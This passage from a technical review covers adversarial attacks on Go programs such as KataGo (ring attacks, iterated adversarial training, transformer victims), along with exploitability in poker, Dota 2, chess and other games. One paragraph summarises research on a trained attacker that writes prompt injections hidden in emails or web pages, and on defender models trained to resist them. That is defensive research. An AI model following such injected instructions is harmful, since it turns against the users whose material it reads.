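If Black plays at B1 or B2, White connects at the other point. Players value this joint because the opponent cannot cut it, but each exchange fills two of the group's liberties. In one published game, the victim had formed a large ring with several of these joints by move 102, and the adversary spent over a hundred moves enclosing it. From move 217, the adversary threatened to split the joints. The victim connected at moves 218 and 220, and its move 222 let the adversary capture the whole ring. The victim could have escaped by capturing some of the stones in atari.

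A second outside attack started from the fully trained original adversary and took another 211 GPU-days to train. The researchers called the result stall-adversary because it passes on its first few moves. Nobody knows what the passes achieve. The victim's network receives only the last five moves of the game's history, so the passes soon drop out of its input. When the adversary has Black, $v_9$ could pass in reply and win by komi, but a default KataGo setting prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works as Black, though the researchers expect that training under that condition would have produced some other ring attack.

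These are the adversaries' win rates against $v_9$, with their total training compute as a share of the victim's:

| Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_9$ | Probably about 90% | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| atari-adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| stall-adversary | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |

At 512 visits $v_9$ is far above human level, so the defence failed by the standard that Tseng and colleagues set themselves. An attacker with no access to the intermediate victims could beat $v_9$ with a twentieth of the defence's compute. At low search, the new attacks were no harder to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo, although FAR AI's summary *Beyond the Board* describes them as harder. The atari adversary was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended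 network.

Both outside attacks weaken sharply as $v_9$ searches more, losing roughly 270 and 300 Elo points per doubling between 512 and 4,096 visits. This is faster than KataGo improves against ordinary opponents. The original adversary quickly extended its success against the undefended network to high visits, whereas both of these attacks stopped improving. $v_9$ therefore appears harder for an outsider to attack when it searches deeply.

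How much harder is unclear, because attack training is unpredictable. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found the strategy that worked against deep search, and the atari adversary might have done the same with more time. The effect of the starting point is also hard to predict. The researchers expected the stalling adversary, which began from a strong ring attack, to do better at high visits than the atari adversary, but it did not. An earlier adversary that started from the 2022 network's own weights made no progress against that network in 50 million training steps. The results for $a_9$ show that $v_9$ still has weaknesses at high visits.

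### Rings that look alike to people

Every adversary in the nine rounds captured rings, but they built them in different ways:

- $a_1$ kept a small living group inside the ring and got the victim to form a ring with an eye.
- $a_2$ put a very large group inside.
- $a_4$ to $a_6$ first claimed territory of their own and let the victim break in, which cut off a small group at the edge and closed a ring around it.
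- $a_7$ and $a_8$ built inner groups with one or more ko fights.
- $a_9$ began with two kos, then dropped them for the diamond.

To a person, these attacks are minor variations with the same simple defence. Tseng and colleagues think that anyone who could beat one could almost certainly beat them all, but the victim programs had to learn to defend against each variation separately.

The researchers conclude that what the networks learn about one kind of ring does not carry over smoothly to the next. They did not examine the internal workings of $v_9$, so this conclusion describes the failure more than it explains it. One possible reason is the training procedure. In each round the victim plays many games against one adversary with one favourite construction. It can win them by learning to recognise that construction, for instance from the shape of the inner group, and the loss does not favour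 a general method of counting a ring's liberties over this shortcut. The next adversary then only has to change the shape. The nine rounds also added only 256 million training steps in total to a network that had already received 11,841 million.

There is some evidence that the variety of opponents helped. The continuous adversary, which Tseng and colleagues trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, won 5 per cent of games against $v_9$, while $a_9$ won 66 per cent against the December network at 256 visits. Playing nine kinds of live opponent may have protected $v_9$ more broadly than training on hand-made positions protected the December network. But $a_9$ had also trained for much longer than the continuous adversary, which may explain part of the difference.

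### Why attack cost eighteen times as much as defence

Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 5,114 GPU-days and training the victims took 282:

| Round | Victim, GPU-days | Adversary, GPU-days | Most visits the adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
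| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Most of the gap in compute arises because the adversaries needed 14 times as many training steps as the victims; each step took only about 1.3 times as much compute. A victim meets the attack in its games from the start of training and has to learn the right response, whereas an adversary has to discover an attack that is not yet part of its play. As in the earlier attacks, the adversary has to start against a victim with very little search and work up from there.

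Some of the computation was avoidable. In the fourth round, the researchers moved the adversary from an intermediate version of the victim straight to $v_4$ at 64 visits, where it won 3 per cent of games and did not improve. More training against the intermediate version raised this only to 5 per cent. Starting again from $v_4$ at 4 visits worked, and the researchers estimate that doing this first would have saved 420 GPU-days. Excluding those GPU-days and $a_9$, which no victim trained against, the ratio would be about 13 to 1.

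The compute needed to train adversaries also weakened the defence. From the fifth round to the eighth, the adversaries never practised against a victim using more than 64 visits, while the victims trained with 300. In the ninth round the victim won about 97 per cent of its games against $a_8$ throughout training, so it had little left to learn from them. Tseng and colleagues doubt that victims learn anything useful from such weak adversaries. The experiment is therefore a less demanding test of iterated training than its nine rounds suggest. Of the adversaries that the loop produced for later victims to train against, only $a_1$ and $a_2$ had practised against a victim searching as deeply as the victims did in training.

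A defender who wants to get ahead of attackers has to find weaknesses as well as train against them, so the ratio doesn't mean that defenders have the advantage. The two together took about 4,400 GPU-days up to $v_9$, not counting the original adversary. An attacker needs only one success, and training the atari adversary from random weights took 1,401 GPU-days.

### Proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, since defending against each known attack takes little compute. Producing that many attacks would require methods that use much less compute than current ones. One candidate is latent adversarial training, which disturbs the numbers inside the victim's network instead of searching for moves that cause a mistake. It would avoid most of the computation needed to play out games, but nobody has shown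 that such disturbances resemble the errors that real rings cause. Another is relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker only has to describe a situation where the victim would fail, not construct it.

The alternative is to make the victim learn more from each attack, so that it could learn about all kinds of ring from a few. Existing training methods for Go do not achieve this, and the researchers offer no tested method that does. They also suggest training against a population of strategies.

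OpenAI has reported more encouraging results from a related method for language models. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that another model reads, such as an email or a web page. Several defender models trained at the same time and earned rewards for resisting the attacks and finishing their tasks. With only one defender, the attacker had often settled on a narrow type of attack. The researchers then used GPT-Red's attacks to train the language model GPT-5.6, which then resisted more than half of the attacks in every group held out of its training, and up to 89 per cent in some. In a separate set of tasks, fewer than 4 per cent of GPT-Red's new attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. This looks like the generalisation that the Go victims lacked, but the tests are hard to compare. GPT-Red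 could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, whereas the adversaries that beat $v_9$ had trained against $v_9$ itself for hundreds of GPU-days. $v_9$ also looked robust against $a_8$, which had not trained against it. The tasks differ too, since GPT-Red typically changes one document or tool result, while a Go adversary has a hundred or more moves to set a trap. OpenAI also used about as much compute on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for its recent main models, and Wallace and colleagues still consider robustness far from solved.

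## Replacing the convolutional network with transformers

All the programs known to misjudge rings use convolutional networks, though for the closed-source Chinese ones this is only very probable. Both defences above kept that design and changed the games the network trained on. If convolution itself causes the mistake, a different type of network might avoid it without training on extra rings.

### How a local count goes wrong

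A convolutional network stores a set of numbers for every point on the board. Each layer recomputes the numbers at a point from those at the point itself and its eight neighbours, so information moves at most one point per layer. The layers do not share weights, so training has to find a useful rule for each layer separately. This is easy for the running count in Wu's hypothesis, which adds each stone's liberties to the total from the previous stone in its group.

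Number the stones of a group in order. Let $\ell(i)$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and $m_k(i)$ the count at that stone after $k$ layers. In one direction along the group, the rule is

$$m_k(i) = \ell(i) + m_{k-1}(i-1), \qquad m_0 = 0$$

Here is the small ring from the account of the first ring attack again:

```
7   O O O O O O O
6   O X X X X X O
5   O X O O O X O
4   O X O . O X .
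3   O X O . O X O
2   O X X X X X O
1   O O O O O O O
    A B C D E F G
```

Black's 16 stones have two liberties, D3 (next to the stone at D2) and G4 (next to F4). If the count travels anticlockwise, this is what happens at D2:

| Layer | Liberty that has just reached D2 | Count at D2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D3 | 1 |
| 13 | G4, from twelve stones back | 2 |
| 17 | D3 again, after a full lap | 3 |
| 29 | G4 again | 4 |
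| 33 | D3 for the third time | 5 |

The correct total is 2, but the count grows with each lap of this ring. The 2022 KataGo network has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, which is enough for five laps and a count of 10.

If White holds B6 instead of Black, the ring becomes a chain with ends at B5 and C6. Its liberties are the same, and the white stones inside still cannot get out, because C5 and B6 touch only diagonally. D2 now receives no liberties from one side and one from the other, and adds one of its own, so its total is 2 no matter how many layers follow. This fits Wu's edited test positions, where breaking the ring removed KataGo's errors whether most of the liberties lay outside the ring or between the ring and the group inside it.

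Wu compares the recounting to a common programming mistake in which code follows connections without marking the places it has visited. Such code works on trees but fails when the connections form a loop. Tiny loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and it appears in almost every game.

The example simplifies what KataGo does. KataGo's input already includes the exact number of liberties for groups with up to three, so recounting should matter mainly for rings with more than three. Nobody has found such a count inside the network. The channels around layer 26 that react to rings are evidence of an error specific to rings, but they don't show how it arises.

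Networks may use a similar shortcut to judge eyes. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule usually works, and a network can apply it by checking a three-by-three square of points. It fails for a two-headed dragon, a ring-shaped group that lives with two eyes that look false. According to Wu's forum post, which luigi quotes, people knew several years before the ring attack that Go programs often misjudged two-headed dragons. The attack was the first automated search for such positions.

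### What attention changes

A transformer divides the board into pieces called tokens. In each layer, self-attention lets every token draw information from every other token, with weights the network computes from their contents. Information can therefore travel from one corner of the board to the opposite corner in a single layer. In principle, the network could collect all of a group's liberties from across the board at the same time and count each one only once.

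A transformer would still have to work out which stones belong to the group, and for a long, winding group that could take many layers. Attention also does not prevent a network from learning a shortcut such as the rule about false eyes. When Wu proposed the convolution hypothesis in 2023, nobody Wu knew had tried a transformer in Go, and Wu had no prediction about whether one would do better.

### A transformer trained by self-play

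Tseng and colleagues then replaced the convolutional body of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design that other researchers had developed for images, and kept KataGo's inputs and outputs. Each token covered a two-by-two block of points, so a full board with a margin added took 100 tokens. They started with 4 layers and moved to 8 and then 16, training each larger network on its predecessor's games before it played its own. They did not train on games by convolutional programs or use KataGo's custom starting positions.

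Training the transformer took 563 V100 GPU-days, under 3 per cent of the compute used to train the 2022 KataGo network. The resulting program needs far more search than KataGo's own networks to play well. Its estimated rating is 3,863 at 32,768 visits, just below the highest human rating ever, and 3,974 at 65,536 visits.

Games against people support the estimate. With 65,536 visits, the transformer played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and rose to ninth place there. It also beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. *Vision transformer*, a page on FAR AI's website, explains that Li won the first game from the flying dagger opening and agreed to avoid it in the second. The old weakness in that opening had returned because the transformer was trained without KataGo's custom positions.

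The original cyclic adversary, which had not been trained against the transformer, won 2.5 per cent of games when the transformer used 512 visits. That is close to its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and far more than a novice-level player would be expected to win. In the published sample, it won by around 100 points or lost by 260 or more, the same all-or-nothing pattern as in its games against KataGo.

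Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned this adversary against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, with the victim limited to 2,048 visits. The new adversary won 78 per cent of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. It tends to crowd the board and build small groups inside the victim's ring. In one game it had built its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around the group at move 248. Seven moves later the transformer captured the inner group, which should have ended the danger, but the adversary played back into the space and built another group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

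Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits. Pelrine gave the stones around the ring plenty of liberties, so the transformer would have to recognise the danger early to save itself. It resigned after 244 moves.

Fine-tuning the adversary took 73 per cent as much compute as training the transformer, and the adversary's total, including its earlier training against KataGo, was 4.7 times the transformer's. The result therefore shows that the weakness exists in a transformer, but it doesn't show that an attacker could find it from scratch with a small fraction of the victim's compute, as was possible against KataGo.

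### What the experiment rules out

*Vision transformer* concludes that convolution is not the root cause of the weakness. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without a convolutional body. It does not show whether convolutional networks recount liberties in the way Wu described, since two types of network could misjudge the same shape for different reasons. Wu's explanation also included the scarcity of rings in the training games, and the transformer's training games presumably contained just as few.

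The transformer's adversary beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13, and the transformer, using 512 visits, misjudged a ring that Tseng and colleagues built by hand on an 11-by-11 board. Because rings are shorter on small boards, these failures suggest that the problem is not that 16 layers are too few to work out which stones connect around a large ring. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper transformer would help, though they do not rule out a much deeper one or some other design.

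The researchers also trained a small convolutional network under similar settings as a control. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this network, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. The control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which may mean that transformers are slightly more robust than convolutional networks of equal strength. However, the difference was small and comes from only one training run of each kind.

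### A network with both kinds of block

Ju and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result for attention in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Their design, ResTNet, places transformer blocks among convolutional ones, and each token covers a single point instead of four. They first trained six-block networks by self-play on a 9-by-9 board and tested them against early KataGo networks. The purely convolutional network won 55 per cent of its games and the pure transformer 40 per cent. The best mixture, two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block and then the same again, won 61 per cent.

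The full-board experiment compared a network of ten convolutional blocks with one in which three of the ten were transformer blocks. To save compute, both were trained without self-play, on a million games between strong human players from the online server Tygem. The test positions came from 24 recorded games in which the original cyclic adversary had played KataGo.

| Measure | Convolution only | Mixed |
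|---|---|---|
| Error on ring positions | 2.58 ± 0.59 | 1.07 ± 0.37 |
| Probability of losing to the adversary | 70.44% ± 3.34 | 23.91% ± 3.13 |

The error measures how well a network predicts who will own the stones at the end of the game. An additional output gives each point a number from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and Ju and colleagues average the squared differences from the true result. Predicting the wrong owner with full confidence gives a squared difference of 4, while answering 0 everywhere, which favours neither player, gives an error of exactly 1. The convolutional network therefore did much worse than a network that always answers 0, and the mixed network did about as well as one. The mixed network may have given values near 0 for every ring, but it would also score about 1.07 if it were right about roughly 73 per cent of the stones and wrong about the rest, all with full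 confidence, which would fit its losses in actual play.

For the second measure, each network took over from KataGo in positions where a ring was already on the board and played on against the adversary. Because the adversary's moves are partly random, Ju and colleagues played each of the 24 positions 30 times, for 720 games per network. Starting from a finished ring makes this a good comparison of how the two networks handle rings, since neither can do well just because its style makes rings hard to build. But the margins of error are too narrow, because they match those for 720 independent games, and 30 replays of one position provide little information about other rings.

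Attention also helped with ladders, another old weakness of Go programs. Ju and colleagues froze each network and trained a small output layer to predict from its activations whether the chased stones would escape. Accuracy was 59 per cent for the convolutional network and 80 per cent for the mixed one. Both tests suggest that attention makes it easier to combine information from distant parts of the board.

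Nobody trained a new adversary against ResTNet. Ju and colleagues tested it only against the original one, which had learned to beat KataGo, and left other adversarial strategies to future work. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe against that adversary until Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary against it. ResTNet, a mixed network, lost nearly a quarter of its games even to the original adversary, and would probably lose many more to one trained to beat it.

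### KataGo's transformers

Tseng and colleagues found their transformer slower to train than convolutional networks and weaker for the same computation per move. This is no longer true of the best transformers. On 29 July 2026, the KataGo project released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. On 25 August it added the first transformers to its volunteer-run training and said that self-play would soon switch to them. On 15 September it reported that training was fast and healthy, but that problems with it were probably still holding the transformers back. The strongest network with a reliable rating on the project's site is now a transformer.

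The updates mention no test on rings, and none appears to have been published elsewhere. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted the strongest of the new networks, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. Ring attacks also involve complicated fights, but rings seldom occur in the games that AI Sensei's customers upload, so improvement in those games is weak evidence about rings.

Even if the new networks handled rings well, it would be hard to attribute this to attention. KataGo's training games have included ring positions since December 2022, so the new networks have probably learned from several years of them. A fair test would compare them with a convolutional network trained on the same games, and would train a new adversary against each.

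### Too few rings to learn from

Since convolution is not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, which may explore too little. Vulnerable rings are rare in normal games, which fits this explanation, and so does the effect of adding them to self-play. Two months after ring positions began to appear in KataGo's self-play, Wu saw dramatic changes in how its networks evaluated many of them, and the evaluations were still improving. The convolutional network could therefore learn much more about rings than it had from ordinary self-play.

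The transformer had a similar training history. It became vulnerable to both adversaries early on, and its vulnerability did not appear to decline as the program got stronger. The vulnerability dropped whenever a larger network started from random weights, then rose quickly as that network trained on its predecessor's games. More self-play of the same kind would evidently not remove it.

Rings are scarce in human games as well as in self-play, so a network trained on either gets too little experience of them. The convolutional network that Ju and colleagues trained entirely on human games also misjudged rings badly. Contested rings are so rare among professionals that, according to Wu, a notable case makes the Go news. Self-play could in principle generate the missing games, but not while both copies of the network evaluate rings as safe.

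Scarcity of training examples cannot be the whole explanation either, because KataGo's networks kept losing to new kinds of ring after training on many old ones. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu attributes this to the number of possible combinations. Liberties may be shared or not, eyes may be large or small, and three or four groups may be fighting at once, possibly with a ko. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas the networks seem to need examples of nearly every combination. Wu considers the problem fundamentally unsolved, although KataGo now correctly judges most of the positions it used to get wrong.

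A commenter on the LessWrong post where Wu set out the hypothesis argued that poor generalisation and flawed self-play could reinforce each other. A network unable to recognise rings in general might learn to defend against them in one corner, forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and repeat this cycle forever. The nine rounds of iterated training support only part of this prediction, since new kinds of ring kept working but the victims did not forget the old ones. More exploration would therefore help only if it reached very many kinds of ring, or if the network learned more from each one.

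## Other games and other ways of training

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and suggested repeating their attack in other games. Few researchers have tried this against strong programs. Poker provides the most precise evidence, because poker researchers could estimate exploitability long before anyone attacked KataGo. For most other games, the evidence comes from matches against people.

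### Poker

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards and may bet any amount up to all of their remaining chips. The game has over $10^{160}$ decision points, so the strongest competition programs of 2016 used a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. They computed an approximate equilibrium for the simplified game and matched each real situation to the closest one in it.

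Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, measured how badly such programs could lose. They used local best response, the hand-tuned attack that Timbers and colleagues later compared with their trained adversary. It works as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat all the two-card hands that the opponent could hold as equally likely.
2. After each of the opponent's actions, update these probabilities from the program's strategy, as Timbers and colleagues' method does. This requires querying the program's strategy for each possible hand, much as a gray-box attacker queries KataGo's network.
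3. Choose the action with the highest expected winnings, assuming that nobody bets again afterwards.

For a raise of size $a$, the expected winnings are

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\bigl[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\bigr]$$

where $P$ is the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, $f$ the probability that the opponent folds, and $w$ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and a bet of 10 makes the opponent fold 40 per cent of the time. If the attacker beats the remaining hands 40 per cent of the time, the bet is worth 4 + 0.6 × (8 − 6) = 5.2. Checking with an overall winning chance of 45 per cent is worth only 4.5, so the attacker bets.

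As with a trained adversary, the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on what the program could lose. In big blinds per hand, they were:

| Program | Attacker only calls or folds | Attacker may also bet the pot or all its chips | Attacker has 56 bet sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 4.04 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 3.85 | 4.68 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 | 3.76 |
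| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 2.60 | 3.30 |
| Program that distinguishes all hands | −0.42 | −0.54 | 2.40 |

In the last two columns, the attacker bet only in the final two of the four betting rounds, because it tends to bet too much too early.

A player who folds every hand loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand. The four competition programs lost more than four times as much to this simple attack, although the top three programs in the 2016 competition had finished within 0.024 big blinds of one another. Act1 was the least exploitable of the four in these tests, yet it had lost to Slumbot in the competition, so competition results were evidently a poor guide to how much a program could lose in the worst case.

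Most of the losses came from treating different hands as identical, since the attacker already won heavily with bet sizes that the simplified games included. The program in the last row avoids that error but includes only a few bet sizes. It would lose at most 0.09 big blinds a hand to an opponent who used only those sizes, but it lost 2.40 when the attacker used others. The negative figures in its row mean that the attacker lost money to a program that a best response would beat, which shows how uninformative a lower bound can be.

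These weaknesses arose from simplifications that the poker programs' designers chose, whereas KataGo trains on the full game. The programs were also not superhuman. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) explains that no-limit poker programs became superhuman only after developers added search during play. Still, in poker as in Go, a program can do well against its rivals and very badly against an opponent who studies it.

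### An attacker that deletes moves

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies a more powerful attacker. The victim learns a small game by self-play. Before each of the victim's decisions, the attacker may delete some of the legal actions, as long as at least one remains. The attacker learns which deletions harm the victim most, while the victim continues training under them.

The poker games ranged from Kuhn poker, where the victim faces 6 distinct situations, to a 40-card variant of Leduc poker with 5,531. In the largest game, the victim lost an average of 0.09 a hand without interference, 0.63 with random deletions and 3.00 with learned ones. The choice of situations mattered as well as the number. When Kujur limited random deletions in ordinary Leduc poker to the same number of situations as the learned ones, the victim lost 1.03 a hand, compared with 2.32 with learned deletions.

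A poker player can't prevent an opponent from folding. If an attacker in Go could remove legal moves, it could delete Black's saving move at D3 in the small ring from the account of the first ring attack. Black would then lose the ring without misjudging anything. Even a perfect strategy could suffer such losses, so they don't measure exploitability. They are more relevant to a program whose options can be removed by outside events, such as a platform withdrawing a function or hardware failing.

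### Open matches in Dota 2 and Generals.io

OpenAI twice invited people to find weaknesses in its programs for Dota 2, a video game in which two sides try to destroy each other's base. The first program, in 2017, played one against one and had beaten several top professionals. Visitors to a tournament then played over 1,000 games against it. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists three methods that worked. One required only skill, and another used items that gave the player an early advantage in speed. The third, which is closer to the attacks in Go, was to keep luring the computer-controlled soldiers on the program's side away from their usual path until dozens of them were chasing the player around the map. The program's undefended tower eventually fell.

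Its successor, OpenAI Five, controlled a team of five and beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, considered one match insufficient evidence of broad competence. OpenAI therefore opened the program to the public for four days to see whether creative or unusual play could exploit it consistently. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215, or 99.4 per cent. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0 per cent.

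Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. These figures don't fit the paper's, since they would leave only 23 wins for the other 25 teams, each of which won at least once. If one team did win ten, luck cannot explain it, because a team with a one per cent chance in each game would need about a thousand games to win ten, far more than anyone could play in four days. The team either was exceptionally strong or had found something that worked repeatedly.

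GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who said that players had catalogued the program's weaknesses but found none of the easy exploits that hand-written game programs have. The matches did test whether people could exploit the program, but players had only four days to practise. KataGo had been public for more than three years before a trained adversary exposed its weakness with rings.

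OpenAI also trained a much more successful opponent, Rerun, from scratch with about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. If the two sides of the map are equally good, OpenAI Five's exploitability is at least 0.48, about as high as KataGo's. However, Rerun learned by ordinary self-play and was the better player, so its wins are not evidence of a blind spot.

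Generals.io is a browser game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and win by capturing the opponent's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program trained for seven days on four GPUs, playing only against the current version of itself. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18 and led the public rankings in all ten weeks of its deployment.

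Straka and colleagues evaluated the program through public games, these two series and matches against two other programs, but not against an opponent trained to beat it. The player who lost 189–67 evidently did not find a reliable trick in 256 games. The program lost 40 of 346 games to people rated below 80, while the best players' ratings exceed 100. These losses need not indicate a weakness, because even perfect play sometimes loses in a game with hidden information. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid gives more reason for doubt, because when they trained it on wins and losses alone, self-play settled on an overly aggressive strategy that opponents could exploit. The new program was also trained only on wins and losses, so it could have a subtler version of the same problem despite its strong results on the ladder.

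### Chess

No published study appears to have trained an adversary against Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish. In the closest work, Fluri and colleagues searched for positions that Leela evaluates inconsistently. They generated the positions directly, whereas an adversary would have to reach them through legal moves in a game against the program.

People have found weaknesses in chess programs without such a search. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes anti-computer tactics, which players developed to exploit blind spots in how programs reason, and highlights Hikaru Nakamura's results against modern programs. It also notes that current programs still blunder when they have little time to search.

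Even a very large search can fail in a position designed to defeat it. In a puzzle that *Chess AI* (2021) analyses, Leela examined 60 million positions without finding the forced checkmate. It spent 92.5 per cent of the search on a wrong first move and 7.4 per cent on the right one, partly because of the probabilities from its policy head. The solution includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the checkmate. When the researchers played the first move for it, Leela found the rest after examining 5.5 million positions.

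KataGo's search fails on rings for a similar reason. But nobody has shown that an opponent can steer Leela into positions like the one in the puzzle. Chess may be harder to attack because captures simplify the board and let a search reach clear outcomes sooner, but this is a guess until someone makes a serious attempt.

### Minimising regret

Wang and colleagues list several training methods that might be more robust than plain self-play. One is counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which the poker programs above used to solve their simplified games. The algorithm keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. Regret is how much more the player would have earned by taking that action there than by following its strategy. In the next round, the algorithm chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for rock, paper and scissors are −2,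 3 and 1, it plays paper three-quarters of the time and scissors one-quarter. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each decision point as if the player had done everything possible to reach it.

The average strategy over $T$ rounds approaches an equilibrium with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In limit hold'em, where the rules fix the bet sizes, a program called Cepheus essentially solved the game with a version of CFR, using over 900 processor-years of computation. But the guarantee covers only the game the algorithm runs on. The no-limit programs had come close to equilibrium in their simplified games and still lost heavily in the real one.

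*Student of Games* extends the idea to chess and Go. The program grows a search tree, as AlphaZero does, but uses regret minimisation to choose moves within it. A network trained by self-play evaluates the positions at the edge of the tree. Schmid and colleagues proved that the program approaches perfect play as its computation and the network's capacity grow. Its exploitability was low in games small enough to calculate it exactly, but Go is too large for that calculation. Since the search depends on the network's evaluations, the program could choose bad moves if its network misjudged rings, as happens with KataGo.

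### Populations and leagues

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) prevent the endless cycling of simple self-play by keeping every strategy trained so far. The method plays them all against one another and computes an equilibrium mixture. Reinforcement learning then trains an approximate best response to that mixture, which joins the collection. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the first addition is paper. The equilibrium of these two is to play paper every time, so the next addition is scissors. The equilibrium of all three is to play each a third of the time, and no new strategy can beat that mixture.

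PSRO has no clear advantage where researchers have measured exploitability. A 2026 study by Rudolph and colleagues, cited by Straka and colleagues, compared methods on standard games with hidden information. Carefully tuned policy-gradient learning, which makes successful actions more likely, matched or outperformed PSRO, CFR and a neural version of fictitious play.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, trained in a league of agents with different tasks. The main agents trained to beat the whole league, including its older members. Main exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and league exploiters trained to find weaknesses shared across the league. Like the adversaries in the Go experiments, an exploiter does not have to be good at the game in general, but unlike in those experiments, its opponents learn from their losses. No published study appears to have measured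 AlphaStar's exploitability with an adversary from outside the league.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler population in this way. They trained one agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the opponents and the agent. They then froze the agent and trained new adversaries against it, as in the robot experiments.

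In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam of light. An agent that had learned by plain self-play for 25 million steps lost, on average, to an adversary trained for fewer than 15 million. When the agent had trained against 80 opponents, the adversary needed almost twice as many steps. However, training the agent and all its opponents took 81 times as much computation as plain self-play. A successful attack therefore went from needing about 60 per cent of the computation used in that training to under 2 per cent.

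Czempin and Gleave argue that this is often practical for defenders, since they may have far more computing power than an attacker and can limit how often outsiders query the program. But adversaries that trained for up to 50 million steps eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against the self-play agents, adversaries got worse on average after 20 million steps, apparently because the adversaries' training was unstable, and some of the self-play agents were hard to attack from the start.

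The second game, Simple Push, gave better results. One player tries to work out which of two landmarks is the real target by watching an opponent who knows. The researchers found successful attacks only after they added a message channel that does not affect the game, so a perfect player would ignore it. Agents trained against two opponents were much more robust than self-play agents, and larger populations brought no clear further improvement. An adversary did better than the opponents from the victim's own training only if it trained for at least as long as the victim, and even after twice as long its advantage was small.

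Czempin and Gleave suggest that the population size needed depends more on the number of broad strategies in a game than on the number of positions. This is hard to apply to Go because a person would count all ring attacks as one strategy, but KataGo's networks had to learn about each kind of ring separately.

### Regularised learning in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program called DeepNash for it by self-play, without any search. In games with hidden information, ordinary learning can circle around an equilibrium without reaching it. DeepNash's training avoids this by repeating three steps:

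1. Penalise each player for moving away from a reference strategy. If a player chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the opponent chooses $a'$ with probability $\pi'(a')$, the player's reward $r$ becomes

$$\tilde r = r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\mathrm{ref}}(a')}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\pi'_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference strategies and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty.

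2. Let both players learn until their strategies settle, which the changed rewards guarantee in the exact version of the method.
3. Use the settled strategies as the new references and start again.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wins if the choices match. In equilibrium, both choose heads half the time. If both reference strategies choose heads 99.9 per cent of the time and $\eta$ is 0.2, the first player's strategy settles at 90 per cent heads and the second player's at 26 per cent. The next two rounds give 47 and 39 per cent, then 48 and 50 per cent.

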